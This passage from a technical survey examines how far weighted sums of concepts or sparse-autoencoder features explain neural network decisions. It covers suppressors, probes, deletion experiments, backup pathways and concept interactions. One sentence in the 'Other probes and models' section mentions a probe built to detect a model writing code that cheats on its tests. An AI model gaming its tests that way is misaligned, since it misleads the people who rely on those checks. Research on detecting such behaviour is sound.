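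CBMs with a linear final step have a milder version of the problem. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that a model could identify a bird species equally well by its wing pattern or its beak shape. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose error is within a chosen margin of a good reference model's. To find varied members of this set, they trained several bottleneck models together, with a penalty for producing similar concept scores on the same image. On five image datasets, the models were about equally accurate but relied on different concepts. Each model's sum can still be a true account of its own decisions, but a reader can't conclude from it that the wing matters more than the beak for identifying the species. Some of the variety may also come from the concept scores, since the penalty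 acted on the scores and not on the weights.

### A concept with a large weight and no correlation

A weight can also mislead when there is only one right answer. Let s be a lesion's true amount of pigment, and suppose the model's decision score is exactly s. The pigment detector reads too high in dim photographs, so its score is x₁ = s + n, where n is the dimness. A separate dimness detector gives x₂ = n. The model can recover s exactly by subtraction:

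decision = 1 × x₁ − 1 × x₂ = (s + n) − n = s

Four equally common kinds of photograph show how this works:

| Pigment s | Dimness n | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The average of x₂ is 1 whether the decision is 0 or 1, so dimness has no correlation with the decision. Yet its weight is as large in magnitude as the pigment score's, because subtracting x₂ removes the error in x₁. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. Dimming the photograph would raise both scores equally and leave the decision unchanged, but a doctor who saw "dim photograph, −2" might conclude that the model treats dim photographs as evidence against melanoma.

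*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives the same example with brain recordings. One channel picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier gives them weights of 1 and −1, which cancels the heartbeat. A surgeon who read the weights as a map of the signal's source might operate in the wrong place.

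Haufe and colleagues distinguish the weights, which say how to extract a signal from the measurements, from an activation pattern, which says how strongly the signal shows up in each measurement. For a single output ŝ, the pattern is

a = Cov(x, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

where the covariance measures how far each score rises and falls with the output. In the table, x₁ has a covariance of 0.25 with the decision, x₂ has a covariance of 0, and the decision's variance is 0.25. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), while the weights are (1, −1). With several outputs, the formula becomes A = Σₓ W Σŝ⁻¹, where W holds the weights and the two Σs are the covariance matrices of the measurements and the outputs. Weights and patterns are proportional only if the measurements are uncorrelated with each other, which concept scores seldom are.

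A suppressor can also have a positive weight. Haufe and colleagues constructed a case where two classes differed only in the first channel, but the best classifier gave the second channel a positive weight twice that of the first. The second channel's correlation with the class was 0.04, yet including it raised the classifier's from 0.83 to 0.92.

Making the weights sparse doesn't turn them into an activation pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. In simulations with 64 channels, Haufe and colleagues found that ordinary weights had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern, and L1-penalized weights 0.65. Converting the weights into activation patterns raised all the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99.

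Selecting concepts by difference in averages works especially badly for suppressors. In the table, x₂ has the same average for both decisions, so this method would rank it last. A probe using x₁ alone would fit best with a weight of 0.2 and would explain only 20 percent of the variation in the decision. It would omit a concept the model uses and get the weight of x₁ wrong by a factor of five.

An explanation can report the weight or the pattern. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) treat importance given to a suppressor as a false positive, because the suppressor has no statistical relation to the outcome. They extend activation patterns to nonlinear models by fitting a linear surrogate around one input and measuring how each feature varies with the surrogate's output. They use this output rather than the true label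 because a pattern based on the label would explain the task instead of the model.

But calling the suppressor a false positive is debatable if the aim is faithfulness, because the model does use x₂. If the dimness detector broke and returned 0 for every photograph, the decisions would go wrong. A developer needs the weight to predict that failure, while a doctor who wants to know which visible signs accompany a high score needs the pattern. Patterns can also give a nonzero value to a concept the network doesn't use. If the asymmetry and border scores are always equal and the network uses only asymmetry, both get the same pattern value, although the border's true weight is zero. Haufe and colleagues accept that patterns cannot separate correlated processes.

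Real suppressors are usually less simple than this. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that a real suppressor may also carry a little of the signal, in which case its importance should be above zero, but it is unclear how far above.

### Dividing up shared variance

Correlated concepts also make it harder to audit a network for shortcuts, such as a reliance on rulers. A common audit trains a linear probe to predict each concept from a layer's activations, and treats the probe's accuracy as the concept's importance. (The probes discussed so far instead predict a decision from concepts.) *ICON decomposition* proposes ICON, which instead measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept accounts for, given the other concepts and the true label.

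ICON first uses partial least squares to find the combination of concepts and the combination of activations that vary together most strongly. It removes what that pair explains and repeats the search until a new pair would add less than 1 percent. Within each pair, it ranks the concepts by their squared weights and adds them to a regression in that order, crediting each concept only with variance that the concepts before it did not explain. It records the variance that no concept explains as an unexplained share, so all the shares add up to 1.

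The order matters whenever concepts overlap. Suppose asymmetry alone explains 50 percent of the variance in some activations, the border alone explains 40 percent, and the two together explain 55 percent. Standard methods divide this up in very different ways:

| Rule | Asymmetry | Border | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each explains alone (marginal R²) | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| What each adds to the other (partial R²) | 15 | 5 | 20 |
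| Average over both orders (Shapley R²) | 32.5 | 22.5 | 55 |
| Strongest first (ICON's rule) | 50 | 5 | 55 |

The ICON researchers call their rule a convention, chosen to reduce false alarms during screening. No calculation on the same data could show that the shared 35 points belong to asymmetry. If the network used only the border, and asymmetry came first because of a quirk of the sample, ICON would give most of the credit to the wrong concept. New data could also reverse the order of two nearly tied concepts, leaving asymmetry with 15 points and the border with 40, which is the same problem the lasso has. Users can at least inspect the weights within each combination to see which concepts share variance.

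To compare ICON with seven other methods, the researchers generated simple images in which they controlled every cause. They used a pool of 100 concepts. Only 15 affected the images, so the other 85 had a true importance of zero, although 60 of those correlated with one of the 15. The researchers trained 90 networks and computed each concept's true importance from the effect of changing it on each layer's activations. By default, every method received 500 images and 30 of the concepts. The error runs from 0 for a perfect match with the true importances to 1 for complete disagreement:

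| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the logit | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| Layer before the logit | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

ICON's advantage disappears at the logit, which is what a weighted sum has to explain, because ordinary multiple regression works well for a single number. ICON helps in the earlier, many-dimensional layers, where partial R² needed about 5,000 images to match ICON's error. But a concept can be important in those layers without being important for the decision. In the simulation, 13 of the 15 concepts with a real effect on the images were irrelevant to the outcome the networks learned to predict.

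The results for irrelevant concepts are a strong argument against scoring concepts one at a time. As their correlation with a relevant concept rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes gave them grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while the importance that ICON gave them grew by a factor of at most 1.2.

The skin-cancer test used the network that had never seen the pasted microscope artifact in training. The researchers varied how often the artifact appeared on melanomas in the audit images, raising its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The linear probe gave the artifact up to 12 percent of the total importance, while ICON gave it under 1 percent at every correlation level in the last two layers. A method that never found any artifact important would also pass this test, but ICON did detect real shortcuts. For networks trained with the artifact on a growing share of melanomas,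 the importance ICON gave it in the logit rose from about 0 to 43 percent.

### Sparse probes on SAE features

SAE features seem well suited to a readable weighted sum, because each is supposed to correspond to a single concept. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes that use these features also perform better. They collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had been on a front page, and compared probes on SAE features with five standard kinds of probe on the raw activations.

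To compare SAE probes fairly with standard ones, the study used validation data to pick the best probe for each task and then measured it on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe scored best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes made the average test result slightly worse. Including them also didn't help when examples were scarce, when one answer was rare, or when some labels were wrong. Overall, SAE probes beat the standard ones on only 2.2 percent of the datasets.

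An earlier report from researchers at Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Its probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic approach, the SAE probes' win rate rose to 19.6 percent, but it fell to 8.7 percent once they gave the standard probes a comparable way to use the whole text.

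A less accurate probe can still be a more faithful explanation, so these results don't show that sums of SAE features are bad explanations. They do suggest that the features miss some of the information in the activations, or spread it over more features than a short sum can include. A single feature can also detect a narrower concept than it appears to. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the same sentences, its AUC dropped to 0.64, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

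Some of the selected features exposed problems with the data. In a task of telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing, one feature reached an AUC of 0.82 although it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts tended to end with a period and the human texts with a space. A sum that gave this feature a large weight would be a fair account of how the probe works, and would give users reason not to trust the probe on other data. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same flaw using an ordinary probe, by looking at the words that activated that probe most.

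### Whether the same features come back

Training an SAE starts from random numbers, and a different start can produce a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two SAEs trained on the same data from the language model Llama-3-8B shared only about 30 percent of their features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models the most important features were less likely than others to be shared. They measured a feature's importance by how much worse the language model's predictions became when they set it to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

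The cause is a few enormous activation values that many language models produce. These values make up to 99.9 percent of the variance lie along one direction, which an SAE can rebuild in many ways. For example, it can produce the vector (2, 0) from one feature with direction (1, 0) and an activation of 2. It can also use two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with an activation of 1.25, because their sideways parts cancel. Many SAEs limit how many features are active but not how large their activations are, so different runs can reach different solutions. Deleting the first feature of the pair leaves (1, −0.75). The −0.75 is a new sideways error, and Delisle and Tan traced most of the measured "importance" to errors of this kind.

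Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 4–39.5 percent in the affected models to 73–99.5 percent. Penalizing the size of the activations also worked, because it favors the single feature in the example, whose total activation is 2, over the pair, whose total is 2.5. The two Gemma-2 models tested barely had the problem. But across whole dictionaries, the share of recurring features stayed at 44–68 percent even after the correction, so a sum that uses less important features may still not survive retraining.

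A probe can be accurate even when few of its SAE's features match those learned from more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 percent of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 percent after 50 million. Yet probes that used a single feature were about equally accurate for every amount of training data.

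Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), whom both papers cite, found that unstable features tend to lie in groups that together cover the same directions in every run. If so, a group's total contribution may be reproducible even when its division among individual features is not. An explanation could then report the group's total, much as Faletto and Bien do for correlated variables.

### Overlapping directions

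A network can represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, but only if some concept directions overlap. This overlap can cause double counting when both concepts are active. Suppose concept 1 has direction (1, 0), concept 2 has direction (0.6, 0.8), and both are present with strength 1. The activations are their sum, (1.6, 0.8). A detector that projects the activations onto each direction gives each concept a score of 1.6, because each score includes 0.6 from the other concept. If the true logit is the sum of the two strengths, it is 2, but adding the scores gives 3.2.

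Fitting the weights makes the weighted sum match the logit, but it can give weight to a concept that has no effect on the logit. Suppose the logit depends only on concept 1. The weights that always reproduce it from the two projected scores are about 1.56 for concept 1 and −0.94 for concept 2. Concept 2 is now a suppressor, meaning that it doesn't affect the logit, but its negative weight subtracts the part of concept 2 that got into the score for concept 1.

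Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that the angle between two directions is not enough to show how much they interact. Their measure, effective interference, multiplies three quantities:

interference = overlap × how often both are active × average product of their scores when they are

If two concepts have an overlap of 0.6 and are active together on 10 percent of images, with an average product of 2 on those images, their interference is 0.12. Two concepts with the same overlap that never occur together have no interference, so double counting is not a concern. When interference is positive, the two components reinforce each other in the rebuilt activations, and when it is negative they partly cancel, as the sideways parts do in Delisle and Tan's case.

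An SAE can learn to correct its scores so that it doesn't count the overlap between features twice. Costa and Tolooshams tested SAEs on the language model Pythia-160M. SAEs that had to use the same directions to compute scores and rebuild activations, and had no other way to correct their scores, reduced the overlap between features that were often active together. SAEs with separate directions for computing scores, or with an adjustable constant in each score, could compensate in other ways and kept more of the overlap. Two SAEs with equally overlapping features can therefore differ in how much one concept's presence inflates another's score.

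## Whether the model uses the concepts a probe finds

A network's activations can contain information that has no effect on its output. For example, if a lesion classifier detects edges, a probe can probably tell from its activations whether a photograph includes a ruler, even if rulers never change the classification. An accurate probe shows that a concept is decodable, meaning that it can be read from the activations. Testing whether the model uses the concept requires changing the activations and checking how the output responds.

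*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose a network stores the same quantity twice, so that its activations are always (x, x), and uses only the second copy to compute its logit. A probe on the first copy predicts the logit perfectly with a weight of 1. That weight implies that raising the first copy by 1 would raise the logit by 1, but the logit wouldn't change. More data wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a network that used the first copy would give identical outputs on every natural input. This is the earlier problem of correlated concepts, but with the duplicates inside the network.

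### Control tasks and amnesic probing

Early on, researchers worried that a probe might learn a task by itself. A probe for parts of speech could recognize individual words and memorize that "the" is a determiner, so its accuracy would be weak evidence of how the language model represents grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could memorize. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and trained a probe to predict the tags. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

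On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe got 97.2 percent of the real tags right and 71.2 percent of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3 percent and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its random tag never changes, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's tag. In any case, control tasks test the probe and not the model, so even a very selective probe can find information that the model ignores.

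In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts words, uses a property by deleting that property from its activations. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions the probe used, and repeated this with new probes until one did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations through the rest of the model. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions.

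| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy before | Word accuracy after | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries well (always guessing the same answer is right about 59 percent of the time), yet removing the boundary information did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties in the study, the rank correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removing the property was only about 0.09, although six is a small sample.

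BERT may still use phrase boundaries, because these results come from the last layer, with the word to be predicted visible in the input. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, removing phrase ends from the last layer lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 percent, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3 percent. Removing phrase ends from a middle layer did the most harm, so BERT may use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and rely on them little in the last.

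### The parts of a truth probe that affect the answer

Amnesic probing tests a whole property, but an additive explanation is more detailed because it gives each term its own importance. After rewriting the truth probe as a sum over SAE features, Tiwari and colleagues tested individual terms by deleting some of the features from the model. Each term, fᵢ(wᵀdᵢ), is a feature's activation times its weight.

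They showed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. From the activations at layer 20, the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. The researchers then ranked the SAE's 16,384 features in two ways:

- By alignment with the probe, |wᵀdᵢ|, which is the size of the feature's weight in the sum.
- By the gradient of the model's margin, logit(True) − logit(False). This is how fast the margin changes when the feature's activation changes slightly, ignoring the sign and averaging over the statements.

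Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Chance would give about 0.6, so the overlap is real but small, and the rank correlation was 0.10. The researchers next deleted features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activations. They compared features near the top of both rankings (shared), an equal number of high-ranking probe features that were not near the top of the gradient ranking (probe-only), and an equal number of random features. These are the shares of answers that flipped:

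| Test | Shared | Probe-only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 13–27% | 6% | 1% |
| Mean of five resamples | 10.5% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Rankings from one half of the data, deletion on the other | 12.2% | 8.5% | 1.0% |

The 13 percent figure is for 16 shared features, and the 27 percent figure is for 54. The model kept answering "True" or "False", so garbled output didn't cause the flips. Deleting the probe-only features changed the probe's output about five times as much as deleting the shared ones.

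The strong effect of the shared features is not very surprising, since the researchers selected them partly for their influence on the same margin. But a large gradient alone didn't guarantee a strong effect. The 16 features with the largest gradients flipped only 5.4 percent of answers.

The weak effect of the probe-only features is more informative, because a reader of the sum would expect the features with the largest weights to matter most. Some of that weakness came from how the group was chosen, since it excluded the features with the largest gradients. But deleting the 16 features with the largest probe weights, with no exclusions, still flipped only 6.1 percent. It also removed more of the activations than deleting the 16 shared features did (13.9 percent of their length, compared with 5.7 percent), so the shared features' larger effect wasn't due to removing more.

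The shared features seem to push the model towards saying "True", whether or not the statement is true. In a run with 800 statements, deleting these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Those are 12 percent of the 710 answers that were originally "True" and 4 percent of the 90 that were originally "False". Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent.

Flip rates are also a crude measure of influence. A deletion can halve the margin without flipping the answer, and effects in opposite directions can cancel. As the researchers deleted more of the shared features, the flip rate rose to 31 percent at 96 features, then fell to 10 percent at 126 because the last deletions moved the margin back.

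### Weights, contributions and effects

A feature can have a large weight and contribute nothing because it isn't active, as with the ruler in the invented lesion classifier. Ranking features by probe weight doesn't account for this.

Tiwari and colleagues therefore took activation into account when selecting features. They trained a sparse mask to reproduce the probe's output from as few contributions fᵢ(wᵀdᵢ) as possible. The mask's top 16 features included only three of the 16 with the largest weights. Deleting the mask's top 16 flipped 17.6 percent of answers, while deleting the 16 with the largest weights flipped 6.1 percent. Deleting the entire probe direction flipped 18.1 percent.

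The title *Decodability is Not Causality* is a little misleading about the paper's own probe, because the model's answers did depend on the direction that the probe reads and, once activations were included, the probe's sum pointed to features that mattered. An explanation should therefore report each concept's contribution to the sum, or at least not rank concepts by weight alone. But a concept's contribution to the probe's output may be very different from its effect on the model's logit.

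Guo and colleagues estimate the effect on the model directly. For the deletion of one feature, their estimate is

effect ≈ average of (−activation × gradient)

where the gradient is that of the model's output. Tiwari and colleagues' gradient ranking left out the activation, which may be why it picked features with weak effects. A feature can have a large gradient and hardly ever be active.

The study covered GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming capitals and doing arithmetic. FDFI is a recent statistical method that scores features while allowing for correlations between them. For the features it picked, the effect of moving the activations along a feature's direction, as estimated from gradients, was typically only 2.8 to 4.6 percent of the probe's coefficient. So if the coefficient implied that a feature would raise the output by 1, the estimated increase was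 typically less than 0.05. When the researchers made small changes of this kind, the actual effects matched the gradient estimates almost exactly.

When the researchers deleted single features, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97 percent of cases and the probe in only 17 to 35 percent. The probe could score below chance because the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. It read only the final token, so it predicted zero for any feature that was active only on earlier tokens. Probes that averaged over all tokens mostly avoided this problem but still overestimated the effects.

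Guo and colleagues also proved that the gap between the probe's prediction and the first-order effect has exactly three parts:

gap = curvature + omitted variables − covariance

1. Curvature (they call it the Stein residual) arises because a straight line fitted across many inputs can have a different slope from the model's response to a small change in one of them.
2. The omitted-variable part arises because the probe gives a feature credit for everything that usually changes along with it, while the intervention changes only that feature. It accounts for the whole gap in the (x, x) example.
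3. The covariance arises because deletion is a bigger change on inputs where the feature is more active, and the model may be unusually sensitive, or insensitive, on those inputs. It is zero when the intervention adds the same amount to every input.

In the experiments that moved activations along a feature's direction, the first two parts were each typically 40 to 90 percent as large as the probe's coefficient.

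In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Deleting the feature that FDFI ranked first barely changed this. Deleting the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been making the right answer less likely. The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Gradient estimates were also off by more than half for most features when the researchers pushed features to five times their highest observed activation.

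### Other probes and models

Tiwari and colleagues' main result concerns one probe at one layer of one model. They also tried a probe that detects when the model Qwen3-8B writes code that cheats on its tests, but the SAE's version of the activations preserved only 26 percent of that probe's output. Deleting 50 selected features changed 32.7 percent of the probe's classifications on the SAE's version, but only 2.1 percent on the real activations. The sum of features explained even the probe poorly, so it couldn't show which features the model used.

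Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found a similar split with other concepts by tracing which features led to a probe's score and which led to the model's next word. In Gemma-2-2B, deleting the features that led only to a toxicity probe's score cut the score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next word in any prompt. Deleting the features that led only to the next word changed it every time and left the score almost the same. The split was weaker for truthfulness, where deleting the probe's features changed 25 percent of the next words. However, the model was only continuing a text, and the toxicity features might matter a great deal if it were asked to moderate comments.

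### Incomplete removal

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examines 25 prompts on which the language model Minerva-7B suppressed the true answer. Deleting the direction that a linear probe used to detect falsehood restored the true answer on none of them, while deleting the direction for the false answer restored it on 11. This suggests but does not prove that the model doesn't use what the probe detects.

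Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, explains why that conclusion may be premature. If the activations are (y, y) and the probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second copy. If the model reads y from the second copy, its output won't change, even though it needs y. If it reads the first, its output will change, even though y is still available in the second copy. Neither result shows whether the model needs y.

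Jiang tested this on small networks that had learned to track a running quantity, such as whether the number of 1s so far was odd. After he deleted the probe's direction, a refitted probe was as accurate as the original (0.988 in one case, against 0.987 before). On two of the tasks, deleting a single direction lowered the networks' performance by at most 4.9 percent. When he kept deleting directions until new probes failed or he reached a limit of 100, the networks lost 78 to 98 percent of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases. Deleting equally many random directions reduced it by at most 3.9 percent, so the networks needed information that had looked unused when he deleted only one direction.

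Even repeated deletion removes only the information a linear probe can detect. Elazar and colleagues found that later layers of BERT could partly recover the deleted information. When they removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than without the deletion.

### Side effects

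Removing more of a concept tends to damage other information. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) used separate probes in BERT to measure completeness, which is how fully an intervention changes its target, and selectivity, which is how well it preserves other properties. (Hewitt and Liang used "selectivity" for something else.) The target was whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, as in "The boy with the keys locks the door".

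The repeated-deletion method scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. A method that used the same kind of classifiers to switch singular to plural, instead of erasing the distinction, scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure does badly because no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the edited activations correspond to no real input. The scores for erasure are also less certain, because the probes used to check the edits were not trained on such activations. For the lesion classifier, a better test would replace the activations for an irregular border with those for a regular border, rather than those for no border.

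Replacement can still produce unnatural activations. Suppose the natural activations are all the points within distance 1 of the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is not. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that mixing coordinates in this way eventually produces points outside almost any natural region, and they found such shifts with several common methods, including SAEs. A shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. But it may activate a pathway that natural inputs never use, and if that pathway happens to produce the output the researcher expected, the experiment will seem to confirm a mechanism that plays no part in the model's normal behavior.

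### Backup pathways

Deleting a component that the model uses can also leave the output almost unchanged, because other components compensate. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2-small favors "Mary" over "John" by a logit margin of 2.57. Three attention heads, which move information between words, help produce this answer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that deleting all three changes the margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Deleting the three together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of deleting each head alone. The paper also proves that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the intact model.

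Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation isn't dormant at all. They studied True/False answers in four models, including the Gemma model that Tiwari and colleagues used. Instead of simply deleting the signal from the one or two neurons that mattered most, they turned it down by degrees. At a dose λ of 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it takes the value from the opposite statement. Within this range, a later component's contribution to the answer roughly follows a straight line:

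contribution = own + γλ

Suppose a neuron has an own value of 0.5 and a γ of −2. It contributes −1.5 normally and 0.5 when the signal is gone. A researcher who saw only those two contributions might think that a backup had switched on, but the neuron had been opposing the signal and then stopped. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well.

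Later layers may have compensated when Tiwari and colleagues deleted features at layer 20, hiding some of the influence of the probe-only features. One of the opposing neurons that Ahmad and colleagues found in the same model is at layer 38.

A concept's contribution is ambiguous when the concept affects the logit both directly and through later neurons. If a concept adds 3 to the logit directly and causes a later neuron to subtract 1, deleting the concept lowers the logit by 2. Both 3 and 2 are correct, but only 2 predicts the effect of deleting the concept, so an explanation that gives one number needs to specify whether it is the direct or the total effect.

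## What an additive sum does with interacting concepts

A weighted sum gives each concept one weight, which implies that changing the concept always has the same effect, whatever the other scores are. Suppose instead that asymmetry raises a lesion classifier's logit by 3 when the border is irregular and has no effect when the border is regular. A weight of 3 would then be correct only for lesions with irregular borders and a weight of 0 only for those with regular borders, while a compromise of 1.5 would be wrong for both groups.

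The usual measure of this problem is the pairwise interaction. If f(1, 0) is the model's output when only the first concept is present, f(1, 1) its output when both are, and so on, then

interaction = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

The interaction between two concepts is the effect of the first when the second is present, f(1, 1) − f(0, 1), minus its effect when the second is absent, f(1, 0) − f(0, 0). In the example it is 3 − 0 = 3. For any weighted sum it is zero, because both effects equal w₁. It can also be negative, as when either sign alone is enough for a verdict of melanoma and the second adds nothing once the first is present.

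### Three rules and their best sums

Functional ANOVA is a way of splitting any function into main effects, which belong to one input each, and interactions. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, trace it to work by Hoeffding in 1948 on independent inputs. For two concepts,

f(c₁, c₂) = f₀ + f₁(c₁) + f₂(c₂) + f₁₂(c₁, c₂)

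Here f₀ is the average output. The main effect f₁ is the average output for a given value of c₁ minus f₀, and f₂ is the same for c₂. The interaction term f₁₂ is whatever remains. If the concepts are independent, the variances of these terms add up to the variance of the output, so each term accounts for a share of it. An additive explanation can capture at most the main effects.

Suppose two independent concepts are each present in half of all images, and a model outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise (AND). The average output is 1/4. It is 1/2 among images with the first concept and 0 among those without it, so the first main effect is +1/4 or −1/4. The second is the same. The sum with the smallest squared error is therefore −1/4 + c₁/2 + c₂/2:

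| Concepts present | Model (AND) | Best sum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |
| One | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 |

The output has a variance of 3/16. Each main effect contributes 1/16 and so does the interaction, so the sum explains 2/3 of the variance. Treating a sum above 0.5 as "yes" gives the right answer every time. But the sum wrongly implies that adding the first concept always raises the output by 0.5, when the true effect is 1 if the second concept is present and 0 if it isn't.

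Exclusive OR, which outputs 1 only when exactly one of two concepts is present, is the two-concept case of Yeh and colleagues' coin-toss example. The average output is 1/2 whether the first concept is present or absent, and the same is true of the second, so neither has a main effect. The best additive sum is therefore the constant 1/2, which explains none of the variance.

In the third rule, the model multiplies two scores, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best sum is again −1/4 + c₁/2 + c₂/2. Each main effect has a variance of 3/144 and the interaction has a variance of 1/144, so the sum explains 6/7, or 86 percent, of the variance in the model's output, even though the model does not add the scores.

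These shares depend on the data as well as the model. If each concept in the AND rule is present with probability p, the best sum explains 2p/(1 + p) of the variance, which is 95 percent when p is 0.9 and 18 percent when p is 0.1. If the scores in the product rule ran from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, the sum would explain none of it. A good fit therefore doesn't show that a model adds its concepts, because the inputs may rarely have brought out the interaction.

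The share of variance that main effects explain varies just as widely for trained models. Ferrere and colleagues measured it by decomposing the outputs of several models, using ordinary input features instead of concepts. Main effects explained 0.3 percent of the variance for a transformer that classified poker hands, which makes sense because a seven is worth little without another seven. They explained 36 percent for a deep network that predicted the results of a computer game, and almost 100 percent for a model that classified mushrooms by features such as odor. But the near-perfect fit for mushrooms applies only to the 8,124 feature combinations in the data, out of about 10¹⁴ possible ones.

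### When the revealing cases are rare

The interaction formula needs the model's outputs for all four combinations of two concepts. Ferrere and colleagues give an example in which the two concepts never occur together, so only three combinations exist. A sum with a constant and two weights has three adjustable numbers, so it can match any three outputs exactly, whatever the model would do if both concepts were present. Ferrere and colleagues choose the version with no interaction because it is simplest, which is a reasonable default but doesn't show that the concepts don't interact in the model.

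Concepts that nearly always occur together cause almost as much trouble. Suppose 49 percent of lesions are asymmetric with an irregular border, 49 percent have neither sign, and 1 percent have each sign alone. One model requires both signs (AND) and another requires at least one (OR). The best sums are

AND: −0.01 + 0.5c₁ + 0.5c₂

OR: 0.01 + 0.5c₁ + 0.5c₂

Each explains 98 percent of its model's variance. The models follow opposite rules for a lesion with one sign, where the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1, yet their explanations are practically identical. In a sample of 1,000 lesions, only about 20 would reveal the difference. (The earlier problem with correlated concepts was that the data couldn't determine the weights. Here the weights are well determined and still hide the rule.)

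A researcher can create the missing cases by changing only one of the two concepts, but this carries the same risk of unrealistic inputs as a deletion test. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, notes that replacing features only with values that normally occur together avoids that risk but answers a different question.

### Logits and probabilities

As the invented lesion showed, contributions add up as logits but not as probabilities, so whether concepts interact depends on the scale. Take a model with a constant of −4 and two concepts that each contribute +3:

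| Concepts present | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.02 |
| One | −1 | 0.27 |
| Both | 2 | 0.88 |

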